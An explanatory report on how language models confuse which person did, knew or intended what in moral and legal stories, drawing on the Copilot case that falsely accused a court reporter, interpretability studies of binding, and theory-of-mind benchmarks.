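# Keeping each person's acts and intentions separate in moral and legal reasoning by language models

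## Why each person's acts and intentions must be kept apart

In moral and legal reasoning, attribution means assigning an act, a mental state, responsibility or guilt to a particular person. An actor is any person in a narrative to whom a reader can assign an act, a mental state or blame. A judge with a case file and a reader of a crime novel must both consider each actor separately to work out who fired the shot, who knew that the gun was loaded and who wanted the victim dead. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, do similar work when someone asks them to summarise a trial, judge a dilemma or predict a sentence. Their answers are of little use if they get the facts right but assign them to the wrong actor.

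One such failure became public in Germany in 2024. Martin Bernklau, who had reported for years on trials in the Tübingen area, typed his name and town into Copilot to see what it made of his articles. According to The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024), Copilot described him as a child molester, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a fraudster who preyed on widows. The people accused of those things were defendants in trials he had covered. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* said Copilot had confused the accused with the reporter. It quoted one answer in which a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau confessed in court, "ashamed and remorseful". Bernklau then asked whether he really was a convicted father. Copilot answered yes and added that it was unfortunate that someone with such a past had a family, according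 to a German television report in which he read the reply aloud (the video-translation company alugha hosts an English transcript). Copilot also gave his address, his telephone number and directions to his home.

Bernklau's attempts to stop the false accusations achieved little. The Tübingen prosecutors declined to bring charges because no real person had written the accusations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. Microsoft promised Bavaria's data protection officer that it would delete the false content, but Bernklau told The Register that the deletion lasted three days. His lawyer sent a cease-and-desist demand, and at some point Copilot seemed to block his name. By late September 2024, Microsoft had set up an automatic reply stating that he was not guilty, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials*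 (2024). In May 2026, Deutsche Welle's *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported only that his legal action had at first failed.

Copilot also accused a criminal judge whose name Bernklau entered as a test. It named the judge as the perpetrator in a sexual abuse case that the judge had decided a few weeks earlier. UTS (2026) recounts that in 2025 Google's AI summaries took a Sydney newspaper illustrator's name from the credit line of a story about a child's disappearance in 1970 and presented the illustrator as the alleged murderer. Google quickly corrected the error. AI systems can also misidentify companies. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court barred Google from repeating AI-generated claims that linked two publishers to scams. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the court found the system had confused the publishers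 with other, shady companies. One source cited in the summary was a law firm's warning about a different business.

The Munich court held Google directly liable because it considered an AI summary a new statement by the company that runs the system, not a list of other people's pages. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, places the ruling in a line of German decisions. One that is closer to Bernklau's situation came in September 2025, when a Hamburg court applied personality rights, which protect a person's name and reputation, to a chatbot's fabrication. These are civil cases and do not change the prosecutors' reasoning, but they suggest that someone in Bernklau's position might now be able to sue a company. However, the Munich order is interim, and Google intends to appeal. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) also notes that a Berlin court took the opposite view in a trademark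 dispute.

There are two proposed explanations for this mistake, and they describe different faults. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words are likely to follow which, and it builds its answer piece by piece from those probabilities. The text it receives is the prompt, which in Bernklau's case was little more than a name and a town. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer whose article Nieman Lab republished from The Conversation, infers that years of court reports had placed Bernklau's name beside words for abuse and fraud, so that these became the likeliest words to follow it. That is plausible, but Thorne had no access to the system. The head of alugha pointed instead to the way Copilot combines Bing's search results with a language model, in which case the confusion may have come from pages the software had just fetched. When someone gives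 a model a whole case file, the story is already in the prompt, so a mix-up is an error in processing the prompt, whatever the model learned in training.

Developers can try to correct a model's habits by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To find out whether that worked, they need a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers that they can use to compare models. The Bernklau case cannot serve as a benchmark because it concerns only one product from 2024, built on GPT-4. It shows that the error can happen and how it can harm the victim, but not how often it happens.

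### Ana, Ben and Cole

In an invented case, Ana robs a shop and wounds a customer with a knife. Ben drove her there, believing she was collecting a debt. Cole, who works in the shop, left the till open for her. He knew about the theft but not the knife.

| Actor | Act | Knowledge | Intention | Duty | Power to prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Took the money and wounded the customer | Knew of the theft and the knife | To steal, and to wound the customer | Everyone's duty not to steal or injure | Complete: she could have stayed at home |
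| Ben | Drove Ana to the shop | Believed she was collecting a debt; knew of neither theft nor knife | To help her collect what someone owed her | No special duty to the shop or its customers | Could have refused to drive, but saw no reason to |
| Cole | Left the till open | Knew of the theft, not of the knife | To help her steal | An employee's duty to look after the shop's money | Could have locked the till or warned the owner, which might have spared the customer too |

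The story states what each person did and knew, but a reader has to infer Ben's intention from what he did and believed, and Cole's duty from the fact that he works there. A model has to make the same inferences, and in each one it could mistakenly apply a correct rule to the wrong person.

Now suppose Ben and Cole swap knowledge and everything else stays the same. Ben drives Ana to the shop knowing that she means to steal but not that she has a knife. Cole leaves the till open because he believes the shop owes her money and she is coming to collect it. Their intentions change as a result, because nobody can intend to help with a theft he doesn't know about.

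| Question | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the money and wounded the customer? | Ana | Ana |
| Who drove, and who left the till open? | Ben drove; Cole left the till open | Ben drove; Cole left the till open |
| Who knew of the theft? | Ana and Cole | Ana and Ben |
| Who knew of the knife? | Ana | Ana |
| Who meant to help Ana steal? | Cole | Ben |
| Who is answerable for helping the theft? | Cole | Ben |
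| Did Cole fail in his duty to his employer? | Yes, on purpose | At most through carelessness |

Ana's row of verdicts is the same in both versions. A model that judged her more leniently in the second would have let a change in someone else affect its verdict on her. Ben and Cole do not simply trade verdicts, because Cole has a duty to the shop and Ben does not. Cole may therefore have to explain why he left a till open on a visitor's word even if he is innocent, whereas Ben has betrayed no employer even if he is guilty. The law of accessories, which covers people who help or encourage another's crime, determines whether the man who knew of the theft must also answer for the wounding. Two versions of a story that differ only in who performs a given act or has a given mental state form a swap pair, which also makes a convenient test.

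### Four questions that depend on one another

The two versions depend on four questions: who did it, who knew, who intended it and who is answerable for it. The answers can differ, though ordinary speech often merges them ("it was Ana and her friends"). Ben contributed to the robbery without knowing of it. If Cole had seen the knife and hoped that Ana would keep it in her pocket, he would have known of the danger without intending the wound. A security guard who watched the whole thing would have done nothing, but he would still be answerable to his employer and the customer because he had a duty to step in and the power to do so.

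Being answerable involves both responsibility, which is how far an actor is accountable for an outcome, and blame, which is how much moral criticism the actor deserves for it. In the first version, Ben bears some causal responsibility for Ana's arrival at the shop but deserves hardly any blame.

The answers to the later questions depend on the answers to the earlier ones. Suppose that, in the first version, a model wrongly concludes that Ben knew about the theft. It then treats his driving as knowing help with a crime, infers that he wanted the theft to succeed, and concludes that he shares the guilt. Every step after the first is sound, but the verdict is wrong because the model misread one clause about a debt. Someone who sees only the verdict might instead conclude that the model is too harsh or doesn't know the law.

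A model can also mix up who did what and still reach the right answer. It might swap the acts, so that Cole drives the car and Ben leaves the till open, but remember correctly who knew what. It would still conclude that Cole helped the thief and Ben did not, because in this story that depends on what each person knew. A grader who checked only the final answer would give it full marks.

Small error rates add up quickly. A case with three actors and four questions about each requires twelve attributions. If a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all twelve right in 0.95¹² of cases, or about 54%. Real errors are seldom independent, because a mistake about what someone knew tends to lead to mistakes about their intention and guilt. Errors therefore cluster in the same cases, and the model would probably get all twelve right in somewhere between 54%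 and 95% of cases. This share, the all-correct rate, matters more to a defendant than average accuracy, because one wrong attribution can harm the person it concerns even when the other eleven are right.

### Swaps, spillovers and leaks

In a swap error, a model exchanges two actors' acts or mental states. A model makes this error if it answers a question about the original story with "Cole thought Ana was collecting a debt, while Ben knew that she had come to steal." This answer is coherent and would be correct for the second version, so a reader has to check it against the original story to catch the error.

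In a spillover error, a model extends one actor's act, knowledge, intention or guilt to others in the same story. For example, it might write "Ana, Ben and Cole planned the robbery together" when only Ana planned it. A wrongdoer's companions, relatives and colleagues seem especially likely to be wrongly implicated, since the text mentions them alongside the wrongdoer. Bernklau's case is closer to a spillover than to a swap, because no defendant was described as a court reporter in exchange. It is an unusual spillover, though, because he was the story's author and not a person in it.

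A knowledge leak is the error of crediting an actor with knowledge that only the reader or another actor has. The sentence "Ben drove Ana to the shop knowing that a customer would get hurt" contains a leak, because the reader has known about the wound since the first line of the story, but Ben had no way to know about it while he was driving. Leaks and spillovers overlap. "Cole knew about the knife" is both, since it attributes Ana's knowledge to Cole. But a leak can also involve something that no actor knew at the time, and leaks concern only knowledge, whereas spillovers can also involve acts and guilt.

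All three differ from inventing facts. If a model writes that Ben waited outside with a gun, it has made the gun up, because nobody in the story has one. Press reports on Bernklau spoke of "hallucination", the usual word for false output of any kind, and in the television report the AI expert Jessica Heesen explained the term as fictitious content that has nothing to do with the truth. That description fits his case badly, because the trials had taken place and the charges belonged to real defendants. Copilot came much closer to pure invention when The Register's own correspondent asked it about the articles he had written and it returned a list of titles that did not exist. The difference affects how one checks an answer. Searching the source for Ben's gun exposes the invention, because the gun is not there. Searching for the theft, the till and the debt finds them all, so a check that looks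 only for the facts will pass an answer that attributes them to the wrong people.

Disagreement about how bad an act was is a separate matter. Two readers can accept every cell of the first table and still disagree about whether Cole should be dismissed or sent to prison. A reader might even blame Ben in the first version, because a man who drives a friend to collect a debt ought to ask a few questions first. That view is severe, but it doesn't change what Ben believed in the story. A model that blames Ben just as much because "he knew she was going to steal" has confused him with Cole. The reader and the model could give Ben the same blame score, and only their reasons would show the difference.

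## How a model ties acts and beliefs to names

To answer a question about Ben, a model has to connect his name with his belief in the debt and keep it separate from Cole's knowledge of the theft. Binding is the internal process that links a name to the attributes the text gives it. Researchers can study binding in open models because anyone can inspect their internal numbers. They have mostly used short texts about drinks, boxes and food, which don't involve crimes but still require the model to find the clause about the right person.

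### Attention and the residual stream

A model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It updates these lists in a fixed series of steps called layers. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has 80 layers. Each layer adds its results to the numbers already in a token's list, so later layers can still use what earlier ones added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the list for the prompt's final token determines which token is likely to come next.

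Attention moves information from one token to another. At each token, the model computes a query, a list of numbers representing what to look for, and compares it with a key at each earlier token, a list of the same length representing what that token offers. The share of information the model copies from an earlier token is proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where q is the query, k is that token's key and d is the length of each list, so a slightly better match can receive most of the attention. In models of this kind, a token cannot receive information from later tokens. In "Ben believed she was collecting a debt", the token "Ben" therefore cannot receive anything from "debt", and the model has to store the link between them at "debt" or somewhere after it.

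### Three lookbacks

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model uses such links. The paper introduces CausalToM, a set of stories that each have two characters and two objects. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant, where Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt asks what one of them believes a container holds. It instructs the model to credit characters only with beliefs about what they did or saw, and otherwise to answer "unknown". Bob therefore has no belief about the cup unless the story adds that he can observe Carla.

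According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first gives every character, object and drink an ordering ID, a small pattern in the residual stream that marks the item as the first or second of its type. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink. The ID depends on the order, not the word, so David in Bob's place would get the same ID.

The model then performs a binding lookback. It copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", alongside beer's own ID, and does the same for Carla, the cup and "coffee". When the question is about Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches this pair with the identical pair stored at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's ID, which amounts to "second drink".

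The model now has the right drink's number but not its name. In the answer lookback, attention searches for the token with the ID "second drink" and retrieves the word "coffee". This indirect method makes some sense because the model processes the story before any question appears. It can label items for later use without working out the answer to every possible question.

The model uses the visibility lookback when the story states that one character can observe the other. At the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions", it forms another ID and copies it to the later tokens, including those in the question. When attention matches the two copies, it brings forward information about Carla, so the model can answer "coffee" when asked about Bob's belief. Prakash and colleagues suspect that this information is Carla's ordering ID, but they say that stories with two characters cannot show whether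 it is.

### How coffee became beer

Prakash and colleagues tested each step with activation patching. They ran the model on two stories, copied the residual stream at chosen tokens and a chosen layer from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. Each experiment used 80 samples.

When asked what Carla believes the cup contains in the original story, the model answers "coffee". A second story uses new drinks and reverses the order, so Carla fills her cup with tea before Bob fills his bottle. The model answers the same question with "tea". For one of these patches, the researchers copied the residual stream at the prompt's last token, a colon, from the second run into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, Llama-3-70B answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the token held the answer itself. When they copied it anywhere from layer 34 to layer 52, the model answered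 "beer".

Beer is the wrong answer to both questions. The second story contains no beer, so the patch cannot have carried the word itself. It cannot have carried only "Carla" and "cup" either, because those lead to coffee in the original story. The result makes sense if the patch carried the equivalent of "first drink", which is tea in the second story and beer in the original. The answer lookback therefore seems to happen between layers 52 and 56. Other patches located the earlier steps. The IDs of characters and objects are at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34 and at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38.

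The same mechanism appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and in Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. However, the researchers patched only samples that the model had answered correctly. Their work explains how a model gets Carla's belief right, and it leaves open what goes wrong when it doesn't. They also measured ordinary accuracy, in ten runs of 100 stories for each model:

| Model | Neither character sees the other | Story states who can see whom |
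|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 39% |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 81% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

Most models did worse when they had to track who could see whom, and adding a third character made this harder. With three characters, three objects and three drinks, the two large Llama models and Qwen2.5-14B could still answer when nobody saw anybody else, but none consistently solved the version with observers. Patching experiments on Qwen2.5-14B showed that it used the binding and answer lookbacks in the version without observers. Nobody has yet mapped the visibility lookback for three people, the number in the robbery story.

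### Longer lists of people

An ordering ID is a good way to tell two people apart, but it becomes less reliable in a list of twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" with between 3 and 20 such groups. They found that models combine three routes to an answer:

- The positional route works out that Tim is in the fourth group and takes whatever drink or food is there.
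- The lexical route searches for the group that contains the word "Tim" and takes its partner.
- The reflexive route follows a pointer that leads straight to the answer. A question such as "Who loves tea?" needs it because "Tim" comes before "tea" and cannot store anything about it. The model instead leaves a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and follows it later.

In ordinary text, all three routes give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts in which a patch would make each route give a different answer. In lists of 20 groups, the positional route almost completely determined the output of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, it accounted for only about 20% of outputs. The lexical and reflexive routes produced many of the others, and most of the rest came from groups near the one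 the positional route pointed to. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

These percentages are shares of outputs after a patch that puts the routes in conflict, so they are not error rates. Gemma-2-2B was 98% accurate on one task before the researchers interfered with its attention. The patches show that position helps the model little in the middle of a list, where much depends on the other two routes.

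The researchers summed up the mixture in a formula for the score that the model gives to the candidate answer in group i:

Yᵢ = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive routes point to, and the w's are weights. Each square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive routes support exactly one group each. The positional term is a bell curve around p, so it also gives some support to neighbouring groups. Its width, σ, is greatest for groups in the middle. The formula's similarity to Gemma's output probabilities was about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all twenty groups as equally likely.

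Longer lists also make longer texts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until all had the same length. The positional route still weakened mainly with the number of groups. But 10,000 tokens of filler left Gemma-2-2B with almost no positional signal for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and also weakened the lexical route. A case file with many witnesses would present both difficulties, many groups and a long text.

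### Wrong answers with the right link inside

Patching correct answers cannot show whether a model that fails never formed the link or formed it but didn't use it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied such failures directly in *Legible Failures*. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, which they called obligations, added 64 random tokens as interference, and then asked for the action paired with one noun. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the residual stream, and applied it to cases the model had answered wrongly.

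Fourteen small and medium-sized models made enough mistakes for the comparison. On those mistakes, the probe identified the correct pairing about 32% of the time on average, against 12.5% for a random choice among the eight. Its accuracy reached 65% in one model. As a control, the researchers kept the list the same and varied only the noun in the question. The probe's output generally changed to match the noun, so the probe was not just picking up the latest or most prominent word.

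They then pushed the residual stream towards the pairing that the probe had found. In a version with six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average, so at least some binding errors arise after the model has stored the correct link. The push also turned 3% to 36% of the correct answers wrong, because the probe itself makes mistakes. The "obligations" were single words without moral content, and the best model, Qwen2.5-14B, was already right in 98% of cases.

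### Who did what to whom

"The lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" contain the same words but reverse who saved whom. Linguists call the one who acts the agent and the one acted upon the patient, and confusing the two is the simplest swap error.

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the internal representations of 94 such sentences with those of their variants. In all four models they tested, "the lawyer saved the author" was closer to "the author saved the lawyer" than to "the author was saved by the lawyer". People who rated the same pairs judged the two sentences with the same meaning to be more similar. Some information about who did what to whom was still present in the models. In BERT, an early Google model, some attention heads (the units that carry out attention in parallel) separated agent from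 patient across twelve sentence constructions.

An earlier experiment measured surprisal, which is higher the less probable a model rates a word. In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024), swapping agent and patient raised surprisal less than replacing them with other nouns did, and the swap had no effect on GPT-2 small. The paper attributes this to the models relying more on which words go together than on sentence structure. Neither experiment measured how often a model would answer questions wrongly. Denning and colleagues deliberately asked none, and their models, which had at most 8 billion parameters, were not trained to follow instructions. A current chatbot would very likely name the rescuer correctly. The results matter more when either person could plausibly fill either role and the model has to rely on grammar alone, as in a sentence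 about one man pushing another in a fight.

Pronouns create a similar problem over several sentences. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024) introduced a test in which a text refers to someone with a pronoun, adds up to five sentences about somebody else, and then requires the original person's pronoun again. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, report that one sentence about another person cut accuracy by 34% in that test, while humans made almost no errors. *GRUFF* (2026) found a dramatic drop in accuracy in German too, even though German marks gender more often than English, which ought to help. In the vast majority of errors, the model repeated the other person's pronoun.

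Trinley and colleagues used patching to find out why. In one text, a technician goes by "they", a customer goes by "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. Correct binding gives "they", a preference for the most recent pronoun gives "she", and a stereotype about technicians gives "he". All three tendencies were active inside the models at once, and a mixture of them accounted for 91% to 99.5% of their behaviour. Recency was clearly distinct from the other two, but correct binding and stereotype overlapped, perhaps because both attach a pronoun to an occupation.

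"They" is also ambiguous because it can refer to one person or several. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well models and humans distinguish the two uses. It excluded fully ambiguous cases, which it notes still cause models difficulty. "They knew about the knife" could be such a case in a statement about Ana and her helpers, Ben and Cole. If "they" meant only Ana, a model that read it as plural would wrongly attribute her knowledge to Ben and Cole.

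### Facts that change

As a story goes on, people also move things, learn things and withdraw what they said. Models handle simple changes well. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories in which a character tidies a room and moves objects between containers. Human readers under time pressure recalled the final location correctly 87% of the time with one object that stayed put, and 65% with three objects and interleaved moves. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect throughout, even with four objects in four places. But each story is only a few sentences long and has one character, so the study tests memory for things and not for people. Drożdż and Heilbron also cite work from 2025 in which much larger models did worse than humans at finding plot holes in longer stories.

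In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested language models on texts that place objects in seven boxes and then add, move or remove some of them. They found no sign that the models kept an up-to-date record of all the boxes. The models gathered the facts about a box only when the question named it. When an instruction removed an object from a box, the models tagged the object as removed without tying the tag to that box. A model can still score well on the standard test with this shortcut, because each object appears in only one box.

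Tang and colleagues therefore wrote texts in which the shortcut would fail. In one type, Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill, the pill in Box 0 is removed, and the model must say what Box 3 contains. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the remaining pill in 56% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. When the text described removing a hat from a box that had never held it, CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of its real box in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When an object was removed and later put back, CodeLlama-13B failed in 62% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 1%. Cancelling the tag inside the model corrected about three quarters of the errors with two pills.

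### Errors these mechanisms would predict

None of these experiments shows which mechanism makes a model attribute an act or intention to the wrong person in a moral or legal story. The predictions that follow are inferences about open models from 2025 or earlier that mostly answered without writing out their reasoning. Written reasoning could help, because it restates the relevant facts closer to the answer.

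Full swaps should be rarer than one-sided errors. A model that retrieves facts separately for each question might retrieve Cole's knowledge when asked about Ben and still answer correctly about Cole, which would look like a spillover. A full swap requires either two such mistakes or a single mistake in storage, where the model attaches the wrong IDs to both men's beliefs and uses them to answer every later question. Distinguishing these cases requires questions about both men.

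In a case with a dozen defendants, the positional route would tend to confuse neighbours in the middle of the list, so the sixth defendant would be more likely to be assigned the seventh's act than the first's. A preference for recent words would instead lead the model to attribute the last-mentioned person's act or state of mind to whoever the question is about. Stereotypes could hurt Ben in particular, because the driver in most robbery stories knows about the plan. A model that failed to use the clause about the debt might rely on that association and conclude that he knew.

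The visibility lookback normally makes one character's information available to another, so its likely error is a knowledge leak. If the model mistook who was watching whom, it would treat a character as knowing about actions they hadn't seen. The lower scores in stories with observers are compatible with such leaks, but they could also come from the opposite mistake of answering "unknown" for someone who saw everything.

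The "removed" tag suggests a way a model could clear the wrong person. Suppose a file records that Ben and Cole were both accused of helping with the theft, and later that the prosecutor dropped the accusation against Ben. A model that attached the withdrawal to the accusation rather than to Ben would also clear Cole.

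## Tests of who knows and believes what

A false-belief test shows whether someone can separate what another person knows from what they know themselves. In the classic version, which psychologists developed for children in the 1980s, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the ball to a box. The child must say where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the ball. Children start to get this right at about age four. The test relies on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, including where they are mistaken.

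Ben's belief that Ana is collecting a debt is a false belief too. It is a first-order belief because it concerns the world. A second-order belief concerns what somebody else believes. If Cole wrongly assumes that Ben is in on the theft, Cole has a false second-order belief, that Ben believes Ana is going to steal. Another person's belief about what Cole believes Ben believes would be third-order, and each further person adds another order.

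A model that wrongly answers "the box" when asked where Sally would look may have attributed the reader's knowledge to her, which is a knowledge leak. It may instead have swapped her belief with Anne's, since Anne knows about the box, or missed that Sally left. Asking where Anne would look could expose a swap, and asking who was in the room could expose a missed event. Most benchmarks publish only the share of right answers, which doesn't distinguish these causes.

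### Early successes and a transparent bag

The dispute over whether language models have theory of mind grew out of tests like this one. In a study first circulated in 2023, Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared several models with 1,907 people on tasks that included false beliefs, irony, hints and social blunders. GPT-4 matched or beat the people on most of these tests, according to *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025). It did poorly on the blunders, apparently because it was too cautious to commit to an inference.

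Tomer Ullman objected in 2023 that small changes to a story could make models fail these tests. In one standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original tasks but often still attributed a false belief to the person after changes like this one. This mistake is the opposite of a knowledge leak, because the model's answer leaves out knowledge that the person has.

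De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles in case his own had entered the training data. All the models scored perfectly on ordinary first-order Sally-Anne tests. On the second-order tests, only Grok-3-mini made a mistake, when it merged two characters' knowledge.

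The models also handled most of the altered stories, but nearly all of them failed on two kinds, those with a transparent container and those with an object placed on top of something instead of inside it. In a story of the second kind, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude predicted that Adu would look on the chest when he returned and called the story "a classic false belief task". The expected answer is that he will see the flower on the suitcase, since it is in plain view. De Haan and colleagues suggest that one has to picture the scene to notice this. Claude's remark is also what one would expect if the model matches stories to familiar plots, as Ullman suspected.

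De Haan and colleagues reply to Ullman more broadly that odd wording can make a model answer wrongly even when it has the necessary skill. In one case, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. They conclude that training models to reason makes them better at finding a solution they could already reach.

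Reasoning models may also have learned to expect false beliefs. On a reworded version of ToMi, a 2019 benchmark of short stories about moved objects, OpenAI's o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of those where the character's belief was true. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 38.5% and 80.5% respectively. But some of ToMi's official answers seem to be wrong. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a program to work out the answers to ToMi's second-order questions, and these matched only 68% of the official ones where nobody's false belief was at stake. If the reworded version has errors at the same rate, a perfect model would score about 68%, still far above 36%. A model that expects false beliefs might decide that Cole knew nothing about the theft.

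In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found attention heads in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and other heads in later layers that retrieve the answer. They consider these mechanisms general, and their comparisons included photographs that no longer match the scene. They leave open whether the model also has processes specific to beliefs. Detecting that a belief is out of date doesn't identify who holds it, so a model would still need something like the lookbacks to connect each belief with its holder.

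### Leaving and rejoining a conversation

Many early benchmarks used very short stories. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) instead uses 256 conversations, with about 10,000 questions. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get coffee while Linda, David and Sally discuss Linda's golden retriever. Kailey then rejoins them without knowing the dog's breed. The model receives the whole conversation, so it has information that Kailey lacks.

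FANToM tests the same fact in six ways. The model must describe Kailey's belief in its own words, choose it from two options, list everyone who could answer a question about the breed, and list everyone who knows the breed. It must also say yes or no, for each person, to whether they could answer the question and whether they know the breed. Under the strictest scoring, a set counts only if every answer is right, much like the all-correct rate. People got 87.5% of sets right when Kim and colleagues left out the free-form question. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 26.6% in its June 2023 version and 14.8% in its October version. Yet the June version scored about 90 out of 100 without step-by-step reasoning on the yes-or-no questions about who had the information. Kim and colleagues call such isolated successes "illusory" theory of mind.

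They also counted the types of error. When models listed who knew something, they more often included people who didn't know it than left out people who did. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the first error but increased the second in most models. The counts separate these two errors but don't identify their causes. A model might list Kailey because it attributed someone else's knowledge to her or because it missed her departure. If it swapped what Kailey and David knew, it would list Kailey and omit David, but two separate mistakes could produce the same list.

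A model's reasoning sometimes makes the cause of an error clear. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) describes a conversation that Victor leaves and later rejoins. When asked who Victor believes joined the conversation later, the model failed to connect "joined later" with Victor's own return. It had misread an event rather than attributed one person's knowledge to another.

Few tests report accuracy by the number of people involved. FANToM comes closest with its second-order questions. Some involve two people, such as what Linda thinks Kailey believes about Linda's dog, and others add a third, such as what David thinks Kailey believes about the dog. Adding a third person did not consistently hurt the weaker models more. GPT-4 scored 66.3% with two people and 67.1% with three. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, dropped from 35.5% to 25.1%, but Llama-2 Chat, which was weaker still, dropped only from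 21.0% to 20.1%.

Newer models do better on FANToM without solving it. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results in which o1-preview answered every question correctly in 44.4% of sets and GPT-4o in 11.1%. *ABACUS* (2026) tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 at its maximum reasoning setting, using its own scoring. It paired questions about the same person and counted a pair only if both answers were right. In the pairs about who had access to a fact, the person knew one thing and not the other, so a model could not pass by always giving the same answer. Kimi K3 got 50% of those pairs right and 70% of the pairs about beliefs. It answered all six questions correctly in 35% of sets, which isn't comparable with FANToM's official score.

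Correct final answers can also hide mistakes about who knows what. In *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), models wrote out the beliefs of every character in 895 stories, then labelled a given list of beliefs. The ten models correctly labelled how many people had access to a piece of information only 56% to 75% of the time, although eight of them scored above 90% on the order of a belief. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but still credited a character with knowledge of an event that happened in their absence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the reference answers after a check against human work on 21 stories, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the examples.

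### What one person thinks another thinks

Hi-ToM, from 2023, extended the tests to fourth-order beliefs. A study by You and colleagues found that many such questions are easier than they look. For example, a model might be asked, "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched someone move the cake and saw each other watching, the model can answer from that event alone and ignore three of the names.

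They therefore defined a question's effective order. For a chain of k people, s₁ is the latest event that determines what the first person believes, s₂ is the latest event that determines what the first person thinks the second believes, and so on. The effective order is

r = |{s₁, …, sₖ}|

which is the number of different events in the list. By this measure, only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions really had order four. Of ToMi's second-order questions, 36.2% had order two.

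Suppose that Ana puts money in a bag while Ben and Cole watch. Cole leaves, and Ben sees her move it to the car. Then Ben leaves, and Cole returns and sees her hide it in a shed. Where does Ben think Cole thinks the money is? The answer is the bag. The question has an effective order of two, since Ben's own belief comes from the second event and his belief about Cole comes from the first. A model that answers "the car" has given Ben's own belief about where the money is instead of his belief about what Cole thinks. Cole does think the money is in the shed, but Ben left before Ana hid it there, so the answer "the shed" would credit Ben with knowledge he doesn't have. The shed is also where the money really is, so a model that gives this answer may not have tracked either man's beliefs.

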